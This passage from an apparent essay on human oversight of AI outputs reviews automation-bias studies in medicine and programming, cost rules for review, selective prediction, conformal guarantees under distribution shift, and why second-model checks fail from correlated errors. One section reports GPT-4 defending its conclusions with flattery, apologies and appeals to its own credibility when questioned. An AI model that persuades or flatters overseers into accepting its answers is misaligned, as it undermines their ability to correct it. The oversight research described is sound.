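Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Some had help from a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The volunteers without the computer did better at monitoring.

Those with the computer missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted them. A doctor using an AI summary can make the same mistakes by not noticing that a drug is missing or by accepting an allergy the patient doesn't have. Fluent wording may make such mistakes more likely, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no study that tested this directly.

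People also tend to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

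This makes a more accurate model harder to review. If its error rate falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, a reviewer will see one error in 500 outputs instead of one in 50, and may catch a smaller share of them. Fewer errors will probably still get through in total. Checking a report is different from finding a tool in a picture, though, so the effect may differ in size.

Time pressure is another plausible cause, but there is less direct evidence for it here. A trial registration published by MedPath lists time constraints, fatigue and financial incentives among the factors that can worsen automation bias in physicians. The trial gave every physician the same 75 minutes, so it could not measure the effect of having less time.

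Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a task takes away operators' practice but still requires them to step in when something goes wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found signs of this at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics adopted it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomized, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

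Even a skilled reviewer with plenty of time needs something to check the output against. The judge who signed the warrant for Robert Dillon's arrest, for example, did not have the evidence that pointed away from Dillon. People are also more likely to accept an output when the evidence exists but is hard to reach. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied more on an AI when its work was harder to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes the same pattern among clinicians.

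### Doctors who received wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. The radiologists rated how suspicious each image was and saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
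|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell by almost 37 percentage points. The experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from AI, not how they work with a real product over months.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each then diagnosed up to six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants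 consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given flawed advice. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 percent in the other. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the planted errors had no effect on those three, physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 62 percent of the cases with bad advice.

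The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect how much correct advice helped one group rather than how much wrong advice misled the other. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did compare decisions made with and without advice. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they had been without any.

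Asking the AI to explain itself does not reliably help reviewers catch its errors. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, which lowered their diagnostic accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions, reports that adding visual explanations did not remove the harm.

### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI system's own mistakes instead of planted ones. The system, CORA, searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers a question and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answers.

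With CORA, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians gave up their right answer in 17 of these, or about a third. They gave up 15 of 23 right answers when they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer, and 2 of 25 when they thought none did.

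The numbers are small, and the physicians judged for themselves whether the citations were supportive. Physicians already persuaded by CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a source link as proof, because a real medical article can discuss the right disease without supporting the conclusion an AI system draws from it.

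### Programmers who checked AI-written assertions

An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true and stops the program if it isn't. Developers could use AI-written assertions to check AI-written code without reading all of it, but they would first need to know that the assertions were right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, could judge such assertions. Each programmer saw 10 short functions, each with an assertion from an older OpenAI model, and decided whether the assertion was correct. About half of the assertions were correct.

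One function returned the items that two lists had in common, listing each item once. Given the lists "1, 1, 2" and "1, 4", it correctly returned "1", but the faulty assertion expected "1, 1". Only 10 percent of the participants who saw this assertion recognized that it was wrong, while 92 percent of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function recognized that it was right.

Overall, participants accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions and 51 percent of the incorrect ones. They reported about the same confidence, roughly 4 out of 5, whether their judgment was right or wrong. Programming experience didn't predict who did better.

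This may be automation bias, or it may just be harder to find a flaw than to confirm that something works. The experiment can't separate the two because it had no human-written assertions for comparison. Kaufman and Murali also asked 10 other programmers to think aloud while judging assertions. They often looked for an input that would break an assertion, but usually only after they began to suspect it. Those who relied partly on intuition were wrong in 7 of 12 judgments. A reviewer could easily make a habit of looking for a counterexample before accepting anything.

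Plain-English comments on the assertions did not improve accuracy. When comments left out part of what an assertion required, participants were less accurate than with exact comments, but more confident than with no comments.

Reviewers took an average of 123 seconds when they spotted a faulty assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. Careful people may both work more slowly and notice more, so the difference doesn't prove that more time would help. But a strict time limit would make it harder for them to work that way.

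### When the model argues back

A reviewer with doubts may ask the model to justify its answer. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who did this with GPT-4. They had to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts.

When the consultants questioned its answer, GPT-4 usually defended it. It first gave more statistics and supporting detail. If they persisted, it apologized, praised them and promised to be more careful, but kept the same conclusion. When they challenged it further, it used a wider mix of arguments and appeals to its own credibility.

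Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, reasonably objects that the study used GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. Newer models may respond differently, and if several brands were defensible choices, a model that stuck to its recommendation was not necessarily wrong. The study is better evidence of how GPT-4 behaved under questioning than of how often that behavior led people into error.

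Models can also change their answers too easily. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested models on 61 medical cases, with either expert or misleading input from clinicians, and found that this input could improve or worsen the models' recommendations. Whether a model keeps or changes its answer is therefore poor evidence about which answer is right.

The researchers Walsh quotes recommend checking facts outside the chat, which gives the reviewer evidence the model didn't select. They also suggest using separate "judge agents" to criticize a model's output. Judge agents may catch some errors, but in the alert-triage tests, several agents agreed on a wrong verdict because they relied on the same incomplete search.

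### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve on the better one's results when that was the person, and to worsen them when it was the AI. The losses were mostly in tasks that required a decision, as reviewing does.

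Those experiments mostly used systems much older than today's language models, but later medical trials show a similar pattern. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, the median diagnostic reasoning score was 76 percent for those with access to a language model and 74 percent for those using only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, so the physicians with access to it gained far less than they could have.

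Newer results are more favorable. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. However, clinicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The paper also cites a review by Wang and colleagues, which found that language models improved clinicians' performance on average for several kinds of diagnosis, although the studies reviewed had a substantial risk of bias.

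### When the model is better than its reviewer

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that receives a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. The system was right on 83 percent of complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right on 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

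If these physicians had replaced the system's diagnosis with their own whenever the two differed, accuracy on the complex cases would have fallen from 83 to 36 percent. This is a strong argument against letting a less accurate reviewer simply overrule a more accurate model.

However, the study tested physicians and the system separately and did not ask the physicians to check the system's diagnoses. Checking can be easier than diagnosing. A doctor might never think of a rare disease but could still order the test that confirms it or rules it out. MAI-DxO was wrong in 17 percent of the complex cases, and a reviewer who caught some of those errors could be useful even if they scored lower than the system overall.

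The study also compared the system with individual physicians, not with the teams of specialists who might handle such cases in a hospital. All of the cases were simulated, so the study could not show whether using the system would make patients healthier. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

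In an earlier study using records of real emergency patients from the same hospital, a reasoning model from OpenAI matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The advantage is therefore not limited to unusual cases from a journal. But a reviewer needs to recognize the cases in which the model is wrong, and an average score doesn't show whether they can.

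### Necessary safeguard or false assurance?

Supporters of human oversight can point out that without review, all 200 errors in the example would take effect, and even the weaker reviewer stops 80 of them. A person can also use information the system never had, such as an alibi or a conversation with the patient. And someone harmed by a decision can ask a person to explain and reconsider it. Shneiderman (2022), in *Human-Centered AI*, argues that good systems can offer high levels of both automation and human control.

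Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 human oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that such policies make matters worse by creating a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt flawed systems, and by letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the employees who operate the systems.

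Elish (2019) calls such an employee a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. The employee takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Amazon's description of its outage as a user's error may be an example.

Both sides can accept the experiments, and they disagree more about what would happen without a reviewer. If an organization would use the system anyway, a reviewer who stops 80 of 200 errors is a clear improvement. But if it adopts the system only because a reviewer makes it look safe, the 120 errors that get through are partly a result of that decision. It would then be fair to compare those 120 errors with the errors people made when they did the work themselves.

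Green would instead put the burden of proof on the organization. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that case. Agencies could still use human review, but they couldn't assume it works just because a person is present. The difficulty is cost, since an agency would need to run a realistic test of its own reviewers for each use.

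### What helps reviewers catch more errors

Reviewers can form their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. A radiologist might rate a mammogram first and then compare that rating with the AI's. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites an experiment in which making people engage with the task first reduced overreliance but took more effort. But the physicians in the CORA study also answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong.

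Making an independent judgment first takes extra time, which limits where it is practical. If each review takes ten minutes instead of two, reviewing 10,000 outputs takes about 1,667 hours instead of 333. It also defeats the purpose of some tools. For example, a doctor who has already read a patient's entire record no longer needs a summary of it.

For summaries and reports, it may be more practical to show the evidence beside each claim. A reviewer can then compare a medication dose with the original note in seconds. The CORA study suggests that this helps if people read the evidence critically. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent when most did not. But the physicians judged only 61 percent of the individual sources to be supportive, so a reviewer needs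 to open the source, not just see that there is one. Checking claims this way also won't show a reviewer which facts the summary left out.

A warning can also direct reviewers to the cases that need checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. They evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group was also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. For each case, this group also saw a score and a traffic light showing how accurate three other AI models judged the advice to be. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't see the warnings (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

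The trial can't show which of the warnings helped. If the other models share ChatGPT's mistake, the traffic light could also make wrong advice look safer by showing green. It is probably best used to choose which advice to check more closely, while still checking advice that gets a green light.

Organizations can measure how well their reviewers do by planting known errors among the real outputs. Airports do something similar with scanners that insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If an organization plants 100 errors and its reviewers catch 40, they probably catch between 30 and 50 percent of errors like those. Planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones, so the estimate may be too high. Someone must also remove all the planted errors before the outputs take effect.

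Planting errors may also improve detection, because it makes errors less rare. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a version for programming classes, in which students find and repair small, realistic bugs in AI-written code.

Workload also affects how well people review. In a small pilot of a paid task lasting under an hour, Kaufman and Murali found that participants began to lose attention after 10 assertions. A reviewer with 10,000 outputs to check is likely to fare worse. Suppose an organization could identify 5,000 outputs that contained 180 of the 200 errors. Reviewers could spend four minutes on each in the same 333 hours. If the extra time raised their catch rate from 70 to 85 percent, they would catch 153 errors instead of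 140. The gain depends on choosing the right outputs, since nobody would check the other half, which contains 20 errors.

Finally, a reviewer who finds an error must be able to stop the output. A "reject" button is not enough if managers count only how many outputs a person approves per hour, or require written justification only for rejections, because accepting a doubtful output is then easier than rejecting it. None of the trials above tested this, because participants could disagree with the AI without annoying a manager or missing a target. Organizations could check whether their own reviewers have the same freedom by reviewing what happened after past rejections, including how often someone overruled the reviewer and whether that person had looked at the evidence.

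## Which outputs should wait for a person?

An output should wait for a person if checking it will probably prevent more harm than the check costs. It should also wait if a mistake could do harm that money can't repair, such as putting an innocent person in jail. The first test is a short calculation, but some of its numbers are hard to get.

### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, c the share of errors a reviewer catches, L the loss from an uncaught error, and r the cost of one review. A review prevents the loss only if the output is wrong and the reviewer notices, so on average it pays when

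p × c × L > r

Suppose 2 percent of outputs are wrong, reviewers catch 70 percent of the errors, and a review costs $5. If an uncaught error costs $500, the average review saves 0.02 × 0.70 × $500 = $7, which is $2 more than it costs. If an uncaught error costs $50, the average review saves 70 cents. Review breaks even when an uncaught error costs about $357.

A team can also use the rule to find the error rate above which review is worth its cost, which is about 1.4 percent for a $500 loss and 14 percent for a $50 loss. The team then needs to know only whether p is above or below that rate.

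### What the rule leaves out

The value of p has to be measured, not taken from the model's stated confidence. If a model outputs 99 percent confidence for every answer but 10 percent of its answers are wrong, reviewing the $500 outputs saves $35 each. Using the stated confidence would set p at 1 percent and put the saving at only $3.50.

Staff can measure the error rate, p, by checking a random sample of recent outputs against independent evidence. If they find no errors in roughly 210 outputs, they can be 95 percent confident that p is below 1.4 percent.

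An average can also hide large differences between cases. Suppose 10,000 outputs contain 200 errors, 45 of them in 9,000 routine cases and 155 in 1,000 unusual ones. If each error causes a $500 loss, reviewing a routine case saves $1.75 on average, and reviewing an unusual one saves about $54. The team should review only the unusual cases, although it would review everything if it relied on the overall average.

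Reviewers also make errors. If they wrongly replace 5 percent of the correct outputs, and each replacement also costs $500, the added loss is 0.98 × 0.05 × $500 = $24.50 per review, far more than the $7 saved. Checking rejected outputs a second time, at $20 each, would avoid most of this loss. Reviewers reject roughly 6.3 percent of outputs, so the second check would add only $1.26 to the average cost of a review. The total cost of $6.26 would still be less than the $7 saved, provided the second check is always right.

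Review also delays every output, including the 98 percent that are correct. If the delay costs an average of $3 per output, a $5 review costs $8 in total and no longer saves money. For some outputs, the delay is the main drawback of review. For example, waiting an hour to disconnect an infected computer may give an intruder time to reach the next one.

Finally, the rule adds up losses as if they all fell on one party. If police skip a check of payment records, they save some staff time, but the person they wrongly arrest may spend a night in jail, as Robert Dillon did. A police department could set L so high that the rule always recommends a check, but someone could later lower it to save money, and the change would look like a technical adjustment. A fixed requirement, such as making no arrest without evidence independent of the match, is harder to weaken without anyone noticing.

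### Letting a model pass on hard cases

An organization can let a model answer the cases it will probably get right and pass the others to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970.

Chow's rule compares the cost of handing a case to a person with the cost of a wrong answer. If the person's time costs $5 and an error costs $25, the ratio is 0.2, so the model should answer only when it is more than 80 percent likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same threshold and points out that only whether the probability exceeds it matters, so cases at 88 and 96 percent both get an answer.

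This is the earlier cost rule with a perfect reviewer (c = 1), so review pays when p is greater than r ÷ L. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $500, the model would need to be at least 99 percent likely to be right to answer without review. If the reviewer catches only 70 percent of errors, that threshold falls to about 98.6 percent because each review prevents less loss on average.

The threshold changes again when one kind of mistake is worse than another. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, consider security alerts for which closing a real attack costs ten times as much as escalating a harmless alert. If the chance of an attack is q, closing the alert costs 10q on average and escalating it costs 1 − q. Escalating is cheaper when

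10q > 1 − q, or q > 1/11 ≈ 9.1%

Many systems use a threshold of 50 percent by default, and the reward that Canale used to train a small triage model implied one of 40 percent. In Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulations, the lower threshold greatly reduced the total cost of mistakes. No analysts took part, and the researchers chose the ten-to-one ratio, so a security team would have to estimate its own ratio.

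These thresholds work only if the model's probabilities are about right, at least near the threshold. Some confidence scores are much better than others for this purpose. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested whether small models could choose which questions to answer by checking their own answers. When Qwen-7B answered 80 percent of a set of science questions, its error rate was 27.1 percent with this self-check and 36.9 percent when it relied on the average probability of the words in its answers. On another set of questions, self-checking made two other models worse.

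*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons a model may need to decline to answer, ambiguity and novelty. An ambiguous case resembles examples of both answers, so a good model's probabilities will be close to even. A novel case resembles little or nothing in the training data, but a model can still be very confident about it. MalConv, for example, was confidently wrong about harmless programs from an unfamiliar toolchain. A confidence threshold would have let those errors through, so a system also needs a check for unfamiliar inputs.

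### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee even when a model's probabilities are badly calibrated. Hobor and colleagues used it to widen numerical ranges, but it also works for labels such as "attack" or "harmless".

A security team might start with 1,000 past alerts that have known correct labels and were not used to train the model. The team scores each alert as 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct label, so a higher score means a larger error. Suppose 90 percent of these scores are 0.7 or lower. For each new alert, the system then lists every label that would score 0.7 or lower, meaning the model gives it a probability of at least 30 percent.

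If the model gives "harmless" 85 percent and "attack" 15 percent, only "harmless" is on the list, and the system can close the alert. If the split is 60 and 40 percent, both are on the list, and the alert goes to a person. In some versions, the list can be empty, which suggests the case differs from the earlier ones.

The guarantee is that about 90 percent of the lists will contain the right label. It holds for a bad model too, but a bad model will produce more lists with both labels and leave more work for people. The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new alerts together would make no statistical difference.

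The guarantee covers all the lists, not just the ones that the system acts on. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show that the error rate among lists with a single label is

(ε − share of empty lists) ÷ share of lists with one label

where ε is the permitted error rate for all lists, here 10 percent. Suppose 60 percent of lists have one label, 40 percent have both and none are empty. A list with both labels always contains the right one, so all the errors are in the single-label lists. Their error rate is 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or about 17 percent. A manager who heard "90 percent guaranteed" might not expect one in six automatic decisions to be wrong. (The formula is exact only if the system learns the right label after every case. Otherwise it is an approximation.)

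Rare cases are another weakness. If 1 percent of alerts are real attacks, a system could leave "attack" off the list every time and still meet the 90 percent target. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe a version that provides a separate guarantee for each category, but the team needs enough confirmed attacks to calibrate it.

Other methods limit harm more directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that limits the error rate among the answers a model gives. The method measures that rate on past cases at different thresholds, adds a safety margin for chance, and picks the loosest threshold that keeps the rate within the limit. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes conformal risk control, which limits the average loss instead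 of the number of errors. A hospital could use it to count a missed allergy more heavily than a misspelled name.

### How changed conditions break the guarantee

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. The threshold of 0.7 that was right for last year's alerts may not be right for this year's.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested conformal prediction on eight supply-chain tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020, used records from the following months to set thresholds so that 90 percent of the lists would contain the right answer, and tested on records from after July 2020. The share of lists containing the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 points in another.

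Models that relied on transaction numbers did especially badly, probably because new transactions have new numbers. Models that relied on more stable information, such as the product or organization involved, mostly kept their coverage. Standard shift detectors flagged all eight tasks, so they could not show which guarantees had failed.

The guarantee can fail even if the cases stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only how they ran eight small language models. They varied the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, and how much they compressed the models to save memory. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the lists contained the right answer 90.2 percent of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings didn't match,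 the average was 63.9 percent, and the worst result was 50.8 percent.

The effect varied widely and was mild on some models and tasks. But a technician who compresses a model to save money could easily invalidate the guarantee without knowing. The simplest remedy is to recalibrate after every change of settings. A team that doesn't know which settings will apply can calibrate for each one and use the most cautious threshold, which sends more cases to people.

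A change in the kinds of cases is harder to handle because recalibration requires recent cases with known answers. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for keeping the error rate below a limit as conditions change, also relies on new batches of labelled cases, which often arrive late. Until they arrive, the safest response to a suspected shift is to send more outputs to people, even though the limit on errors may still appear to hold.

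### What machines can check alone

Some checks, such as software tests, don't need a person or a judgment about confidence. A formal proof is stronger than testing because it shows that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. A simple, well-understood program can check each step of the proof.

But the specification may be wrong. If it contained the earlier misunderstanding about the shop's free delivery, a proof would confirm that the program charges for delivery on every $50 order. A person still has to compare the specification with what the shop wants, but this usually takes much less time than reading all the code.

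Programs can also check some claims against sources, such as whether a quotation appears in the cited document, whether a dose in a summary matches the one in the record, or whether a court case exists in a legal database. A database check would probably have exposed the invented cases in the Tasmanian parole document. It is much harder for a program to decide whether a real source supports a claim, or whether a summary leaves out something important.

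Fixed rules limit what an output can do, whether or not it is correct. A rule might let a coding agent install packages only from an approved list, or deny it permission to delete a live database. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product entirely with code written by the company's Codex agents. Automated rules controlled which parts of the program could depend on which others, and rejected code that broke the pattern, with error messages that included instructions for fixing it. Such rules block a forbidden action however confident the model is.

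### Can a second model do the checking?

Many organizations already use one model to check another. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in November on a survey by the research company GWI, which found that UK business leaders were fact-checking one AI tool with another, although they knew that AI makes mistakes. Of those surveyed, 56 percent said they had made a major decision based on AI output that later proved wrong or misleading. The survey doesn't show whether a second AI tool had checked those outputs, so we can't judge from it how well cross-checking works.

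A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the second accepts 5 percent. If their errors are independent, both will accept 50 out of 10,000 false claims. If the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts, both will accept 500. With a correlation of 0.25, which Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written answers, both will accept about 210.

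The second model is still useful in this example. It flags about 79 percent of the false claims that the first accepts, at very little cost. But about four times as many errors get through as an organization would expect if it assumed the two models' errors were independent. The remaining errors may also look safer, because two models have now passed them.

Pairing models from different families brought only a small benefit. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families by reading signals inside each model. With one way of reading the signals, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Each model's accuracy often mattered more than its family.

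*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies, so these models may be less able to catch each other's mistakes.

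Adding more models doesn't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely more often than the best single model, at 71.8 percent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together. The answer counted as right was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. People often disagree about such questions, so some of the answers counted as errors may have been reasonable readings.

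Checking outputs with a different type of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which choose between fixed options, on grading tasks. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains.

Asking a question in two opposite ways can expose some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If a model says yes to both, a person can tell that one answer is wrong without knowing which. But a model that says no to the first and yes to the second passes the check, even though both answers are wrong.

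Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason to have a person check an output, but a high-impact output shouldn't skip that check just because the models agree. A second model is more useful if it has different evidence from the first. In the Amazon case, another model reading the same outdated wiki page would probably have repeated the bad advice, while one that could inspect the live system might have caught it.

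### Three policies

Some organizations want a person to validate every high-impact output. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends human review for customer advice, policy decisions, system changes and external communications. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, proposes human approval at important checkpoints in an AI agent's work, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. This is meant to make people "meaningfully accountable" for what agents do, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA also recommends regular audits of human oversight because people tend to trust automated systems too much, which is known as automation bias.

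The main objection to human review is the time it takes. A survey for the AI vendor UnlikelyAI, reported by TechRound, found that employees at large UK organizations spend 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and 2 hours 30 minutes checking or redoing its work. UnlikelyAI has a commercial interest in this result, and the respondents were business decision-makers, who may not know how their staff spend time. Even if the figures are wrong, a category as broad as "external communications" could include thousands of routine emails, and reviewers who have to approve them all will probably read them less carefully.

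Under a second policy, a person checks only the cases where the system is uncertain or an error would have serious consequences. *Harness Engineering*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, responds to Lopopolo's account of the OpenAI project. It argues that a good system should not necessarily remove human input but should "direct it to where our input is most important". This uses people's time much better, as long as the system can identify the cases that need them. The policy can miss confident errors, because they look like cases that don't need a person.

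A third policy is to let outputs take effect and check them afterwards. Lopopolo's team comes close to this. In five months, the team, which grew from three engineers to seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests and built up about a million lines of code. People could review the changes but didn't have to, and agents did most of the reviewing. Lopopolo writes that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more code than people can read.

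He also says that this approach would be irresponsible where agents produce less, and that other projects shouldn't expect the same results without similar investment. The product was a test version for OpenAI staff and a few outside testers, so a bug would probably have done little harm. Errors also accumulated as the agents copied poor patterns from existing code. For a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up, but they later gave most of that work to agents.

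Checking outputs afterwards works badly when errors are hard to correct. Gaetano (2026) reports in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* that 26 percent of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company. Although the audits found the errors, they couldn't make readers forget them.

The table shows how the best policy depends on the size of the loss. Its numbers are invented. They assume 10,000 outputs with 200 errors, a cost of $5 per review, and reviewers who catch 70 percent of the errors in the outputs they check. The selective policy reviews 3,000 outputs that contain 150 of the errors. The audit covers 500 random outputs, and staff can fully undo any error they find. Each total is the cost of reviews plus the losses from the remaining errors.

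| Policy | Total cost if an error costs $50 | If it costs $500 | If it costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Audit a sample afterwards | $12,150 | $99,000 | $967,500 |
| Review selected cases | $19,750 | $62,500 | $490,000 |
| Review everything | $53,000 | $80,000 | $350,000 |

Reviewing nothing is cheapest when each error costs $50, selective review when each costs $500, and full review when each costs $5,000. The audit is never the cheapest, because it finds only about 7 of the 200 errors. But without it, or some other measurement, nobody would know there were 200 errors or notice if there were 600 next month. Organizations should therefore audit a random sample under any of these policies, including a sample of outputs that reviewers have approved.

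An organization can also use different policies for different outputs. The selective policy is a sensible default when errors are serious but reversible, but a poor choice for arrests or medical treatment, because it would let the most confident errors through unchecked.

### Where automated flow should stop

A good time for a person to check an AI tool's work is just before the first effect that would be hard to undo. The tool can draft code, write a summary or rank possible suspects without waiting, because these do little harm until someone uses them. If the check comes later, the action may already have begun to cause harm.

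Automatic containment is a partial exception. Security software may disconnect a computer or disable an account when it detects an attack, and waiting for a person could let the attack spread. Reconnecting an ordinary laptop is easy, so it often makes sense to let the software act first and have an analyst review it soon afterwards. Letting the software act first would be reckless for a computer that runs a hospital ward's equipment, because disconnecting it over a false alarm could endanger someone.

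Analysts seldom have a reason to reopen a closed alert, even though closing one looks just as easy to undo. A security team should therefore measure a system's miss rate on the team's own alerts before letting it close them, even if the system did as well in tests as AIDA.

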